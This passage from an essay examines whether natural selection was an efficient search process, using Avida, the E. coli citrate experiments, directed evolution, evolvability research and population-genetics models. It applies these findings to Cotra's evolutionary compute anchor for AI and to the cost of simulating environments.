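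Human ancestors had small populations and low mutation rates. A particular DNA letter changes to another particular letter about once in 10^8 births. With an effective population of 10,000, a harmless first mutation would then take about 10^8 generations, or 2.5 billion years, to occur and spread. That estimate is for one particular pair of changes, but evolution could use any helpful pair, and the genome has vastly more possible pairs than possible single changes. Weissman and colleagues stress that nobody knows what fraction of pairs help, so we cannot use the theory to estimate how much evolution lost by waiting at fitness valleys.

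Sex and changing conditions affect how easily a population can cross a fitness valley. Sex can bring together mutations that arose in different individuals, but it can also separate them again, as Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010) discuss in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*. When conditions change, a mutation that is usually harmful may be useful for a while. *Crossing a fitness valley in a changing environment* (2025) models this as a "pit stop", during which the intermediate population can grow before it crosses the rest of the valley.

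### Stepping stones in Avida

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested how much selection depends on useful intermediates. It used Avida, a system in which short computer programs copy themselves with occasional random errors and compete for processing time. Each population started with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but do nothing else.

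Programs got extra processing time for performing any of nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings of 32 bits and marks every position where they match. The only logic instruction was NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. A program has to use NAND at least five times, in coordination with other instructions, to perform EQU. EQU multiplied a program's processing time by 32, and the simpler functions multiplied it by 2 to 16.

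| Functions that earned extra time | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tested more programs, an average of 21.5 million different ones each, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned a reward. In total, they tested more than a billion programs without finding EQU, whereas the populations with all nine rewards found it about once per 27 million. EQU evolved at least once no matter which one or two simpler functions the team left unrewarded, so no particular one was essential.

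Some of the successful populations passed through versions with lower fitness before reaching EQU. In one population traced in detail, 18 of the 111 steps to the first EQU program reduced fitness. The step just before EQU appeared cut fitness by more than half, and only two programs ever had that version. Yet a descendant gained EQU on the next step, and when the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation in the step just before it.

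Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had biased the experiment by choosing a function that could evolve from simpler useful ones, and replied that evolutionary theory requires this. They also wrote an EQU program by hand, in 19 instructions. It cannot copy itself, so it would have died out immediately in Avida. The programmers didn't need working intermediates, because they could reason about what the finished program had to do.

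### A dispute about citrate

In Lenski's best-known experiment, his laboratory has kept 12 populations of *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, since 1988, all descended from one strain. Every day, researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh liquid, which allows about 6.6 generations of growth. Each population has had billions of mutations (Lenski, 2017). The liquid contains a little glucose and about 12 times as many molecules of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present.

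After about 31,500 generations, one population evolved the ability to eat citrate. None of the other 11 had done so after 65,000. The bacteria already had a gene for a protein that imports citrate, but it was inactive when oxygen was present. A mutation duplicated the gene and put one copy next to a DNA switch that works in oxygen. Zachary Blount, Lenski and a colleague reported in 2008 that when they restarted this population from frozen samples, the ability rarely evolved again, but did so more often from later samples. They concluded that it had depended on earlier mutations.

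Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, obtained citrate-eating bacteria much faster than Lenski had. They gave the bacteria citrate and either no other food or only enough for about six generations. In most of the experiments, they waited a week before moving some of the cells to fresh liquid. Any mutant that could eat citrate kept growing while the others starved. The team isolated 46 such mutants, in as few as 12 to 100 generations. With Lenski's own ancestral strain and the same concentration of citrate, 6 of 12 flasks produced citrate-eating mutants within nine weeks. The team concluded that the long delay was an artifact of Lenski's conditions and that no new genetic information had evolved.

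Blount and Lenski do not dispute the data. In a reply quoted at length in Sandwalk's *An Intelligent Design Creationist disputes the evolution of citrate utilization* (2016), they say that their 2008 work had already produced citrate-eaters within weeks, given the right strain and plates with citrate as the main food. The long experiment was never meant to evolve this ability quickly, and getting it faster under other conditions "in no way undermines" how slow and rare it was under the original ones. They also reject the claim about information. Evolution normally makes new functions by rearranging existing parts, and they quote the biologist François Jacob's description of natural selection as a tinkerer who uses whatever is at hand.

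Later work suggests why the delay was so long. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, put the active citrate gene into strains from different points in the population's history. In the original ancestor, it seemed to raise fitness by about 1%, although the evidence for any benefit was weak. Mutations that improved growth on glucose helped more, so their carriers would have outcompeted the early citrate-eaters. The gene was harmful in 11 of 23 later strains, and in five of those it reduced fitness by more than 20%. Weak citrate-eaters could survive long enough to improve only after further mutations had removed this harm and competition from other improvements had slowed. Selection for larger immediate gains thus kept the population from a much larger food supply for thousands of generations.

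Comparing 31,500 generations with 12 to 100 suggests a speedup of between 300 and 2,600 times. In days, the speedup is only about 75 times, because 31,500 generations at 6.6 a day take 13 years, compared with nine weeks. Starving cells can keep mutating while they hardly divide, so counting generations exaggerates the gap. Much of the remaining speedup comes from strong selection for an ability the experimenters had chosen in advance. They knew that *E. coli* had a citrate importer and that two earlier experiments had switched it on, though they did not have to design the mutations.

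### Evolution run by engineers

In traditional directed evolution, biologists try to improve a protein by mutating its gene, testing the variants, picking the best and repeating. Each round typically takes days or longer. In 2011, Kevin Esvelt, Jacob Carlson and David Liu introduced phage-assisted continuous evolution (PACE), which removes most of the waiting.

In PACE, a phage (a virus that infects bacteria) carries the gene that researchers want to improve, but lacks a gene it needs to make infectious offspring. The bacteria supply the missing protein only if the evolving gene does the desired job, and a steady flow of liquid washes out phages that reproduce too slowly. PACE shortens the generation time and makes selection strong and specific. Researchers can also raise the mutation rate with chemicals or added genes. In one run, PACE completed 200 rounds in eight days, or 25 a day. If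 a traditional round takes four days, that is 100 times as fast.

PACE doesn't remove the need for viable intermediates. Esvelt and colleagues wanted the enzyme T7 RNA polymerase to recognise a DNA sequence that it normally ignores. Phages with the original enzyme could not reproduce on that sequence. The researchers foresaw this problem, so they first grew the phages on a hybrid of the old and new sequences to provide an intermediate step.

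OrthoRep, which Chang Liu's group at the University of California, Irvine, described in its developed form in 2018, mainly removes the limit on the mutation rate. It puts the chosen gene in yeast on a separate piece of DNA that a special error-prone enzyme copies. The gene then mutates at about 10^-5 per letter per generation, about 100,000 times the rate in the rest of the genome. At that rate, yeast's whole genome of 12 million letters would gain about 120 mutations per cell division, which would soon kill the population. If the assumptions behind the formulas of Weissman and colleagues still hold, raising the mutation rate tenfold at both sites makes a two-step crossing about 30 times faster when the first step is harmless and 100 times faster when it is clearly harmful.

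T7-ORACLE, which Scripps Research scientists published in 2025, does something similar in *E. coli*. It also raises the mutation rate about 100,000-fold, and *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes, several times as fast as yeast. In less than a week, it produced versions of an antibiotic-resistance enzyme that let bacteria survive doses up to 5,000 times as high.

These speedups apply to single genes with a function that is easy to test, in organisms that reproduce within minutes or hours. Breeding guppies for larger brains strengthened selection but left the mutation rate and generation time unchanged. The speedups also don't translate directly into a reduction in FLOP, because PACE and OrthoRep reduce rounds and time but still use enormous numbers of phages or cells.

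### Gradient descent cannot plan ahead either

If a network's error has to rise before it can fall further, gradient descent moves the network back down the slope. Random noise and momentum can carry the network over a small bump, but gradient descent, like natural selection, has no information about what lies beyond a large one.

Training removes the need to survive, because a half-trained network that produces nonsense has no competitors that could eliminate it. Developers can even add untrained layers that make the network temporarily worse, or transfer trained parts from another network. But these changes don't come from the gradient. People choose them, or write programs that do, so most of the advantage of foresight comes from whoever decides what to train.

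Being free to pass through steps that wouldn't survive saves little searching unless the designer has some idea which changes to make. A gene of 1,000 letters has 3,000 possible single-letter changes, about 4.5 million possible pairs and about 4.5 billion possible triples. An engineer who knows which three changes to make can write them all at once, however harmful each would be alone. Without that knowledge, the engineer can still ignore survival but may have to test billions of combinations.

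## Did evolution become a better search process over time?

Mutations occur whether or not they would help, but their effects depend on how the organism is built. If organisms changed in ways that made their random mutations more useful, later evolution was a better search than earlier evolution, and a simple program that makes random changes may do much worse than nature did.

The computer scientist Eric Baum applied this point to AI in his 2004 book *What Is Thought?*. He argued that some of the progress relevant to AI came early in the history of life, because the genome's organisation is itself a valuable way to represent designs for an evolutionary search.

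### Why random changes sometimes help

Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, define evolvability as the ability of random variations to sometimes produce improvement. They drew partly on experience in computing. In the 1950s, R. M. Friedberg tried to evolve computer programs by mutating their code. Nearly every mutation scrambled what the program did, so selection had no small improvements to build on. John Koza later succeeded by storing each program as a tree of operations and swapping whole branches between programs.

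The two systems differed mainly in how they represented a program. The equivalent in organisms is the genotype-phenotype map, the way genes produce a body through development. Wagner and Altenberg distinguish a population's variation, the current differences among its members, from its variability, the differences that new mutations could produce. The guppy breeders mostly used existing variation, whereas evolution over millions of years depends on variability.

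Modularity, where each gene mainly affects traits that serve the same function, should make mutations more useful. When researchers switched on the gene *eyeless* in the wings, legs and antennae of fruit flies, complete eyes grew there and responded to light. A mutation that changes where such a gene is active can move or copy an eye without breaking it.

Suppose instead that a mutation improves the eye but also alters ten unrelated traits, with an even chance of harming each. Only about one in 1,000 such mutations (1 in 2^10) would harm none of the ten.

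### Sex in yeast

Sexual reproduction takes time and energy, and each parent passes on only half of its genes. But it recombines genes from different individuals, which speeds up learning in MacKay's model. Michael Desai's laboratory at Harvard tested the effect in yeast, which can reproduce with or without sex. The team kept six sexual and 12 asexual populations, each with an effective size of roughly 100,000, for about 1,000 generations. The sexual populations mated only once every 90 generations, but they adapted significantly faster than the asexual ones.

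The team sequenced four populations of each kind to find out why. In the asexual populations, lineages with different helpful mutations competed, and one lineage eliminated the others. Harmful mutations sometimes spread to the whole population because they were in the same genome as a very helpful one. In the sexual populations, fewer mutations spread to every cell, and the team found no harmful ones among them.

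Desai says in *Why Sex Succeeds* (O'Donnell 2016) that sex lets natural selection do more things at once, and that researchers still need to weigh this advantage against the drawbacks.

### Is the genetic code one in a million?

Cells read genes in groups of three letters called codons. There are 64 codons but only 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, so most amino acids have several codons. Many single-letter errors therefore change nothing, and others substitute a chemically similar amino acid. Freeland and Hurst (1998), in *The Genetic Code Is One in a Million*, measured how unusual this tolerance is:

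1. They kept the natural code's groups of codons but shuffled the 20 amino acids among them at random.
2. For each possible single-letter change, they calculated the change in polar requirement, a measure of how an amino acid interacts with water. They squared these changes and averaged them.
3. They compared the result for the natural code with the results for a million random codes.

In a test that treated all errors as equally likely, 114 random codes did better than the natural genetic code. When the test weighted each kind of error by roughly how often cells make it while translating genes into proteins, only one did.

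Freeland and Hurst used polar requirement because earlier work had found the clearest evidence with it, so their choice of measure favours the natural code. Rozhoňová, Martí-Gómez and colleagues (2024), in *Robust genetic codes enhance protein evolvability*, considered several chemical properties together and found that 5.48% of 100,000 random codes were at least as tolerant as the natural one.

A genetic code that tolerates errors does not necessarily make evolution faster. Smaller changes are less likely to do damage, but they also give selection less variation to act on. To examine this question, Rozhoňová and colleagues used laboratory measurements of every possible variant at three or four positions in four proteins. For each genetic code, they counted the local optima, or peaks, where a population can get stuck.

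For the protein GB1, the natural code produced 115 peaks, compared with a median of 231 for the random codes. Only 0.037% of the random codes did as well. In one test of a bacterial antitoxin, however, the natural code was slightly worse than the typical random code. More tolerant codes generally produced fewer peaks, but the relationship was weak. The natural code may therefore help proteins evolve, but by much less than "one in a million" suggests.

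### Two ways to evolve modules

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved simulated networks towards goals that kept changing but always contained the same subproblems. A network might first have to report whether objects appeared on both sides of an image, and later whether one appeared on either side. The networks evolved a separate module for each side, so they could adapt to a new goal by changing how they combined the modules' outputs. Networks that evolved under a fixed goal had wiring without such modules and were slower to adapt.

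In 2007, Kashtan, Elad Noor and Alon found that changing goals could also speed up evolution towards a given goal, especially on hard problems. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009), Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues found that modules also emerged quickly in a model simple enough to solve mathematically.

It is unclear how often natural environments change in this way. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested an explanation for modularity that works even when the goal stays fixed: connections take resources to build and maintain, so selection favours sparse wiring. They evolved small networks to recognise patterns on both sides of an eight-pixel image. In one group, selection favoured only accuracy. In the other, it also favoured short connections, but in only about a quarter of selection decisions. Each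 group had 50 runs of 25,000 generations.

The team then took networks that had reached perfect accuracy and changed the goal from "both sides" to "either side", or the reverse. The median results were:

| Measure | Accuracy only | Accuracy and short connections |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after 25,000 generations | 98% | 100% |
| Modularity score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
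| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

Selection for short connections made adaptation about 20 times as fast, even though nothing in the first stage rewarded the ability to adapt. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that penalizing connections also led networks to arrange their modules in a hierarchy, which further improved adaptability. But the tasks in the table suited modules unusually well, because each consisted of two separate subproblems and the new goal reused both.

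### How learning turns a needle into a slope

Learning can make evolution easier even if animals don't inherit what their parents learned, an idea known as the Baldwin effect. Hinton and Nowlan illustrated it with a toy model in which only one 20-bit string earns a reward. In the original version, from *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), each bit stands for one possible connection in a network, and the reward requires all 20 connections. Each connection has a gene with three forms: 1 makes the connection, 0 leaves it out, and ? leaves it for learning to set.

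Without learning, selection cannot favor partial progress. Even if an individual with the right string appears, mating with an ordinary partner will probably break it up.

With learning, each individual tries random settings of its switches up to 1,000 times and stops if it finds the useful arrangement. If q genes are ? and the rest are correct, the chance of success during its life is:

1 − (1 − 2^−q)^1000

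| Switches left to learning (q) | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 3% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 5 | almost 100% |

Individuals that succeed earlier are more likely to become parents, and each correct gene halves the average number of guesses needed. This lets selection reward partial progress, although a single 0 still rules out success.

Houghton's *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024) gives typical settings for the simulation: 1,000 individuals, with half the genes starting as ? and a quarter each as 1 and 0. At those proportions, about one individual in 1,800 should succeed, so the first success is likely within a few generations. By about generation 20, the 0s have disappeared, but roughly 45% of the genes are still ?. Selection on the last few genes is weak because learning can set them quickly, taking only about 32 guesses on average for five switches.

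How much learning helps depends on whether we count animals or guesses. Twenty generations of 1,000 animals is 20,000 animals, about a fiftieth of the million that random search would need. But each animal may make up to 1,000 guesses, so the total could reach 20 million. Hinton and Nowlan argue that learning makes evolution more efficient because a guess takes far less time and energy than producing a new animal. Cotra's estimate, however, counts computation for every second of brain activity and none for producing a body. The model therefore shows how learning can reduce the number of animals needed, but not the number of FLOP. A learning method better than random guessing would need fewer trials.

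Houghton shows that cooperation can have a similar effect. In his version, groups of four succeed if each useful gene is present in at least one member. The average number of useful genes per individual quickly rises from 6 to 16 out of 20.

Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that the effect matters only where evolution would otherwise lack a gradual path. The effect also requires animals to recognise when they have found something useful, so that ability has to evolve first.

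### Can evolution learn from the past?

Some researchers argue that evolution can learn to generalise. In 2008, Merav Parter, Kashtan and Alon simulated organisms in a series of environments whose goals shared subproblems. The organisms later adapted more easily to goals that combined those subproblems in new ways.

Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry developed the comparison between evolution and learning in 2016. If selection repeatedly favours long forelegs together with long hind legs, it can also favour mutations that link the genes controlling the two, so that later mutations tend to lengthen all four legs at once. Neural networks can learn associations in a similar way, by strengthening connections between units that are active together. Past selection can thus shape future variation without foresight. But this bias helps only if new environments resemble old ones. The link between the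 legs would be a hindrance if it became useful to lengthen only the hind legs.

*Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) tested whether selection could improve evolvability in real organisms. The researchers required lineages of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch repeatedly, by mutation, between making cellulose and not making it. If a lineage failed to produce the required type in time, they replaced it with a copy of a surviving lineage. Selection therefore acted on the ability to produce the next useful mutation as well as on growth.

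The experiment had four groups of eight lineages. One group died out. In two others, the winning lineages had lost part of their DNA repair system, which raised mutation rates across the whole genome 300-fold in one and 350-fold in the other. In the fourth, one lineage evolved a higher mutation rate only in a gene controlling cellulose. A seven-letter sequence near the start of that gene became prone to duplication. Because cells read genes three letters at a time, one extra copy garbled the rest of the gene and switched it off, and losing the copy switched it back on. Repeated copies also made further copying errors more likely. Mutations of this kind eventually became about 10,000 times as frequent in that gene.

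Mutations in this sequence coincided with a fall in failed switches from 26% to 10%. When the researchers later required a switch every day, the surviving lineages evolved an average of eight more copies.

### Selected for, or a by-product?

Most animals never face a selection regime like this. Barnett and colleagues call the regime contrived, although they think disease-causing bacteria face a similar one when they repeatedly have to evade a host's immune system. The bacteria in the experiment switched between the same two states throughout, so it shows that a lineage can become better at repeating old changes. It gives much less evidence about whether a lineage can become better at producing new ones, such as a larger or better-organised brain.

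Sceptics argue that selection for future variation is usually weak, because a gene that produces useful variation in later generations may do nothing for the animal that carries it now. In a sexual population, recombination also tends to separate that gene from the useful mutations it helped to produce. In *Evolvability: progress and key questions* (2025), Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues summarise Michael Lynch's argument that genetic drift dominates the evolution of genome organisation in animals with small populations. They conclude that nobody has convincingly demonstrated direct selection for evolvability, though they cite the *Pseudomonas* experiment as the kind of test the field needs.

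By contrast, *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* treats that experiment as proof that evolvability is more than a by-product. Each view can be right about different features. Modules may come from selection against long connections, as in Clune and colleagues' simulations, and the genetic code may tolerate errors because errors harm cells immediately.

Traits such as modularity can speed up evolution even if they arose as by-products. Their origin matters to engineers mainly because it affects how hard they are to reproduce. If modules arise whenever selection favors fewer connections, adding a penalty for connections to a computer search may be enough to produce them. If they arise only when lineages compete over millions of years, rerunning evolution will take far more computation, unless engineers can design the modules themselves.

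Evolution also did not necessarily keep getting faster as variation improved. Human ancestors reproduced sexually, developed in a modular way and could learn, but their small populations and long generations limited how much they could gain from these traits.

### Copying nature's search

Cotra's count starts with the first neurons, which appeared long after the genetic code and sexual reproduction. The 10^41 FLOP therefore covers a search that began with much of this machinery in place, and excludes the computation needed to produce it. Engineers who reran evolution with cruder variation might need more than 10^41 FLOP, which would make the discount negative.

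Some of evolution's machinery is easy to copy. The genetic code is a table of 64 entries, and a computer program can recombine two parents' genes in a few lines. Freeland and Hurst generated and scored a million alternative codes in the 1990s, so finding a code from scratch that tolerates errors fairly well takes little computation. Development is harder to copy, because a rerun would need a way to grow brains from compact genomes such that random changes to the genome often produce useful changes in the brain. Engineers would have to learn how animals do this, design a substitute, or search for one. Once they had a good system, they could use it from the first generation and skip the slow early stages of evolution.

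Comparisons between gradient descent and evolutionary algorithms may also understate natural selection's efficiency, because development organises the variation that selection works on. In the experiment on predicting text from scratch, gradient descent was roughly four orders of magnitude more efficient than an algorithm that added random noise to a network's parameters. If organised variation made natural selection 20 times as efficient as it would be with unstructured noise, as short connections did for adaptation in Clune and colleagues' networks, gradient descent's advantage would shrink by 1.3 orders of magnitude. Nobody has measured this effect for brains, so the true adjustment could be much larger or smaller.

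Engineers who train a network with gradient descent don't need most random mutations to be useful, so they don't have to copy biological development. They still need a network design in which small changes can lead to better performance, but they can choose that design themselves.

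## How much did vast populations and a rich world help?

Natural selection tested variation on an enormous scale. By Cotra's figures, about 10^21 animals have been alive at any moment for the past 600 million years. If a typical animal lived for a month, more than 10^30 have lived in that time. The physical world tested them all without anyone having to simulate it, but an engineer who reran evolution on a computer would have to simulate every animal and the world around it.

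### What large numbers make possible

Large populations produce rare combinations of mutations that small ones almost never would. At human mutation rates, a particular pair of DNA changes arises in the same newborn about once in 10^16 births. A species with that many births per generation would produce the pair about once a generation, even if each change were harmful alone. Human ancestors might have waited billions of years for it. Large populations also lose fewer slightly helpful mutations to genetic drift.

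These advantages apply within a species, and Cotra's 10^21 animals belonged to a vast number of species. A nematode passes a helpful mutation only to its own descendants. The ancestors of nematodes and primates separated more than 500 million years ago, and no mutation in a nematode or an insect since then has tested a change to a primate's brain. Worms and insects affected which primates survived, as food, parasites and carriers of disease, but that makes them part of the primates' environment.

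Most of the 10^41 FLOP in Cotra's total therefore took place outside the line of descent that led to humans. Suppose our ancestors numbered ten billion at a time on average, and each brain did 10^10 FLOP/s, which is plausible for a small fish at one operation per synapse per second. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^36 FLOP, or one part in 100,000 of the total. Nobody knows the real average population, and a tenfold change in it would change this estimate tenfold.

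The other lineages were still separate chances for intelligence to evolve. An engineer who reran only the successful lineage would be using hindsight to choose it. We have some of this hindsight, since we know roughly how vertebrate brains are organised, but an engineer who knew nothing about brains might have to try many starting points.

### Why adaptation does not keep pace with population

Even within one species, a population a thousand times as large does not adapt a thousand times as fast. Desai and Fisher's *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection* models an asexual population of N individuals. Each has a chance U per generation of acquiring a helpful mutation, and each such mutation raises fitness by s.

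In a small population, one helpful mutation spreads to everyone before the next becomes established. Average fitness then rises in each generation by:

v = N × U × s²

One factor of s is the size of each improvement, and the other is the chance that a new mutation survives genetic drift. Doubling the population doubles the speed of adaptation.

In a large population, several helpful mutations spread at once in different lineages. As in the asexual yeast, most of those mutations disappear when one lineage displaces the rest. Only mutations in the few fittest individuals have much chance of lasting. Extra members mostly join the majority that will die out. They still help a little, because the leading lineage needs longer to take over a bigger population and can gain further mutations in the meantime. But that lineage grows exponentially, so a tenfold larger population delays it by only a limited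 number of generations. The speed therefore rises with the logarithm of N:

v ≈ s² × [2 ln(Ns) − ln(s/U)] / [ln(s/U)]²

Suppose that each helpful mutation raises fitness by 1% and that one individual in 100,000 acquires one per generation. The first formula applies to a population of 1,000, and the second to the larger ones:

| Population | Generations per helpful mutation | Lives per helpful mutation |
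|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 1 million | 410 | 410 million |
| 1 billion | 190 | 190 billion |
| 1 trillion | 120 | 120 trillion |

A population of a billion adapts 2.2 times as fast as a population of a million, but it uses about 450 times as many lives for each improvement. If every life takes the same amount of computation, the larger population needs about 450 times as many FLOP to make the same progress.

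In *The Speed of Adaptation in Large Asexual Populations*, Wilke allowed mutations to differ in how much they help. The speed of adaptation again grew with the logarithm of population size, and in extremely large populations only with the logarithm of that logarithm.

Both models leave out fitness valleys, and a large population does not always do better when there are many local optima. Handel and Rozen (2009) simulated bacteria in *The impact of population size on the evolution of asexual microbes* and found that large populations often got stuck on a nearby peak. Smaller populations took more random paths and sometimes reached higher peaks, though they adapted more slowly.

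### Sex delays the diminishing returns

Primates reproduce sexually, which reduces the competition between helpful mutations. *The rate of adaptation in large sexual populations with linear chromosomes* (Weissman and Hallatschek, 2013) treats the genome as a series of short stretches that recombination rarely splits. Helpful mutations in the same stretch compete as they would in an asexual population, but they barely interfere with mutations in other stretches.

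With the same mutation rate and benefit as before, and about 30 crossovers (exchanges between paired chromosomes) per genome in each generation, roughly the human number, their formula implies that competition halves the rate of adaptation only when the population reaches about 150 million. Human ancestors had an effective population of only 10,000, so their rate of adaptation would have risen almost in proportion to population size. Beyond a few hundred million, returns diminish here too, and going from a billion to a trillion raises the rate only 1.8-fold. *Rate of Adaptation in Large Sexual Populations* (2011) also finds that the rate grows logarithmically with population size, although larger populations benefit more from recombination.

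The primate lineage had too few members to adapt quickly, while most of the computation in Cotra's estimate took place in animals so numerous that extra members probably added little.

### How much variation abundant species hold

Large populations can also store variants that are useless now but valuable when conditions change, so selection can act without waiting for new mutations. *Embracing Complexity*, a review of evolution experiments in yeast, finds that populations with much existing variation adapt rapidly, and that this variation responds to selection before new mutations do. Separate populations can also preserve different designs, including some that a single winning lineage would have eliminated.

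However, abundant species have much less genetic variation than we would expect from their population sizes. *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size* (Buffalo, 2021) compared 172 groups of animals, mostly single species. Their estimated populations ranged over 12 orders of magnitude, but their genetic diversity (the share of DNA letters that differ between two typical genomes) ranged over only about three. If diversity depended only on mutation and drift in populations of those sizes, it should have varied far more.

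One reason is that many animals contribute almost nothing to later generations. In some marine species, a few parents produce most of the surviving young, so the effective population can be a hundredth to a millionth of the headcount. Abundant species also tend to have less recombination, which increases competition between helpful mutations. Buffalo calculated that even strong selection would not explain the whole shortfall in diversity, which biologists call Lewontin's paradox. The diversity measure mostly reflects common variants, so very large populations may still hold many more rare ones.

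### How small could an engineered population be?

The number of animals in a species depends on food, space and predators. Nothing adjusts that number to make the evolution of intelligence efficient, so Cotra thought natural populations were probably far too large for a search meant to save computation. In the asexual example above, shrinking a population from a trillion to a million makes adaptation 3.4 times slower but reduces the number of lives needed for each helpful mutation by a factor of nearly 300,000.

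An engineer could not shrink the population indefinitely, because drift would eventually overwhelm selection for small improvements. In a population of a million, selection can still favour advantages well above one part in a million. Large populations also average out luck, so a small one needs more reliable tests, such as long tests of cognition alone.

A computer can keep rare variants without a large living population. Animals have to feed and breed in every generation to preserve a design, but an engineer can save thousands of old designs to disk and revive any of them later. Storage takes almost no computation, so a search can keep much of the benefit of a varied population without the FLOP needed to simulate a large one.

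### A world that nobody had to compute

Evolution's environment is harder to replace. Every animal lived in a consistent, extremely detailed physical world with no programming errors to exploit. Animals also created new problems for one another. When prey became faster, predators needed more speed or cunning, and better predators in turn made survival harder for the prey. Such arms races produced new problems for hundreds of millions of years without anyone designing them.

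Nuño Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that Cotra counted only the neurons. What neurons do depends on what the animal senses, so a simulation also has to compute the surroundings. A program that plays Go, for example, needs the state of the board as well as the player's network. Jennifer Lin, as summarised by Ahuja and Schmidt, similarly argues that a rerun of evolution would need a complex environment, a way to connect brains to it through bodies with senses and limbs, and a suitable range of brain designs to search. Given the state of virtual reality, Lin doubts that simulating the world would be a technological bottleneck, but thinks it could take a significant fraction of the total computation.

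The 10^41 FLOP already includes part of the environment, because Cotra counted the brains of predators, prey and rivals. It leaves out everything else, including bodies, plants, microbes, weather and physics. An engineer could also leave out worms and insects, since their lives were not trials in the search that produced primates. But they were part of the primates' environment, so the engineer may have to replace them with something simpler.

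Ahuja and Schmidt's table lists widely varying estimates of the computation missing from Cotra's total. The lowest is about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly what one copy of the video game Minecraft would use running for 600 million years. An estimate for the whole Earth based on thermodynamics is 10^45 FLOP, and one based on molecular detail is 10^60.

The molecular figure comes from *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, which gives the total as 10^70, although its inputs multiply to 10^60. The post argues that selection acts on whole organisms in their environment, so computation in the brain deserves no special status over what happens in the heart or the outside world. This fairly describes what nature did, but a rerun of evolution needs only enough detail to distinguish better brains from worse ones. An engineer could represent digestion by a single number for stored energy,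 unless the details of digestion affected which brains did well.

It is unclear how detailed a world must be to produce intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate the simplest world that could do so and made little progress. They add that such a guess would undermine the purpose of the anchor, which was to rely on what evolution actually took.

In the online discussion of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor”*, one commenter asked how detailed an environment Cotra's compute budget would allow. Simulating the environment with 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s would add less than half to the 10^25 FLOP/s for neurons. Spread over Earth's surface, this would provide about 10^12 FLOP/s for each 10-metre by 10-metre square, comparable to a powerful graphics card, but only about 4,000 FLOP/s per worm. The commenter estimated that giving every worm its own graphics card would add about seven orders of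 magnitude, and considered this unnecessary. Sempere replied that the simulation could not treat each square separately because objects would move between them.

### Cheaper tests of intelligence

A test of intelligence can be much simpler than the natural world. The rules of Go fit on a page and a computer can update the board almost instantly, yet people study the game for a lifetime. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a world champion in 2016, first learned to imitate expert games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned through self-play alone. Self-play creates something like an evolutionary arms race, because the opponent improves along with the player, and it adds only the computation needed to run a second copy of the player.

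Cotra argued in 2020 that some abstract mathematical worlds might take little computation and still support very intelligent agents. Text, code, images and video take even less, since the computer only has to read them. For systems that learn by playing video games, Cotra's impression was that the player and the game engine used roughly similar amounts of computation. Cotra thought environments that take little computation would probably be enough, but was not confident of this.

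Software is a convenient environment because it responds to what the system does. Suppose a programming task takes a million tokens, or about 6 × 10^18 FLOP for a model with 10^12 parameters. If the tests then run for ten minutes at 10^11 FLOP/s, they add 6 × 10^13 FLOP, or 1/100,000 of what the model uses. Even if the tests took a thousand times as long, the model would still use most of the computation.

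Recorded data is more limited than a world an agent can act in. A video shows what happened when someone pushed a cup, but not what would have happened if they had lifted it. One commenter in the discussion pointed out that a data set would have to work as a lookup table, recording the result of every action an agent might choose. An agent that can act doesn't need the table because it can try an action and observe the result.

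Like evolution, engineers can also use the real world, without spending any FLOP on simulating its physics. They can have a robot drop a real cup, or check whether a chatbot's advice satisfied a real user. But robots break and people take time to answer, so engineers can't speed up these trials as they could a simulation. A company with a million robots would collect a million years of experience per year, whereas evolution had vast numbers of animals for 600 million years.

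### Simulated and generated worlds

Simulations have shown that a richer environment can change what evolves. Stanford HAI's *How Bodies Get Smarts* describes "unimals", simulated creatures whose bodies evolve by mutation and selection while each individual learns to control its own. Those that evolved in more complex environments were better at learning new tasks. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) survey research on designing bodies and controllers together, and treat the task environment as a third part of the design.

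Realistic bodies and surroundings remain difficult to simulate. *The embodied brain* (2026), which reviews simulations of animals' brains and bodies, notes that many models use rigid body parts and lack detailed muscles and sense organs. Environments are especially hard to model for flight and swimming, where the body constantly interacts with moving air or water.

Neural networks can now generate worlds as well. In August 2025, Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, which turns a text description into a scene that a user or an AI agent can explore in real time. That November, the company reported that its game-playing agent SIMA 2 could improve by practicing in such worlds. This removes much of the work of building environments by hand, but the network has to compute every frame. Genie 3's worlds stayed consistent for only a few minutes, and the company described interactions among several independent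 agents as an unsolved problem, whereas evolution's arms races involved many such agents over millions of years.

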